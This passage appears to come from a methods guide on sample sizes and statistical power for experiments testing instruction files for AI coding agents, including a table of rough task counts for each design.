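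The difference between two effects has twice the variance of either effect if their errors are independent. Detecting a difference as large as the effect therefore takes twice as many tasks, and four times as many runs because there are four arms instead of two. If the difference is half as large as the effect, it takes eight times as many tasks and 16 times as many runs. This makes it much harder to support claims that an instruction works better with one model, harness or file layout than another. McMillan's design, for example, had much less power to test combined factors than single factors.

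Studies of moderate size can still detect large interactions. In Liu and Han's data, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses when running Qwen3.8-27B, but about the same as them when running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A test on 447 tasks gave strong evidence that the gap between Claude Code and OpenCode differed between models (p = 0.002).

### Rough sizes for each design

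The numbers below are based on 80% power, independent tasks and, unless stated otherwise, a two-sided 0.05 level and one run per task in each arm. The numbers for task success are also based on 27.6% of tasks being discordant, which is high for an unscreened benchmark. In the conflict probe, each pair of rules runs once, and a coin toss decides which rule goes in which place.

| Design | Unit of analysis | Test | Rough number of tasks |
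|---|---|---|---|
| File present or absent, 10-point effect on success | Task | McNemar's exact test | 215 |
| The same, with three runs per arm | Task average | Paired permutation test | 75 to 150 |
| Adherence to one rule, rising from 5% to 65% | Task | McNemar's exact test | 12 |
| Real file or placebo, 5-point effect | Task | McNemar's test | 865 |
| Removing each of 18 rules, 10-point effect | Task | McNemar's test with Holm's correction | 400 |
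| Skill that agents open in 40% of runs, 10 points per use | Task, counting unopened runs | McNemar's test | 1,350 |
| Conflict probe, one place winning 65% of conflicts | Pair of rules | Sign test | 85 pairs of rules |
| Serious bug, falling from 5% to 1% of runs | Task | McNemar's exact test | 290 |
| No effect on success larger than 5 points | Task | Two one-sided tests | 945 |
| Two agents' effects differing by 5 points | Task | Paired test on the difference between effects | 1,700 |
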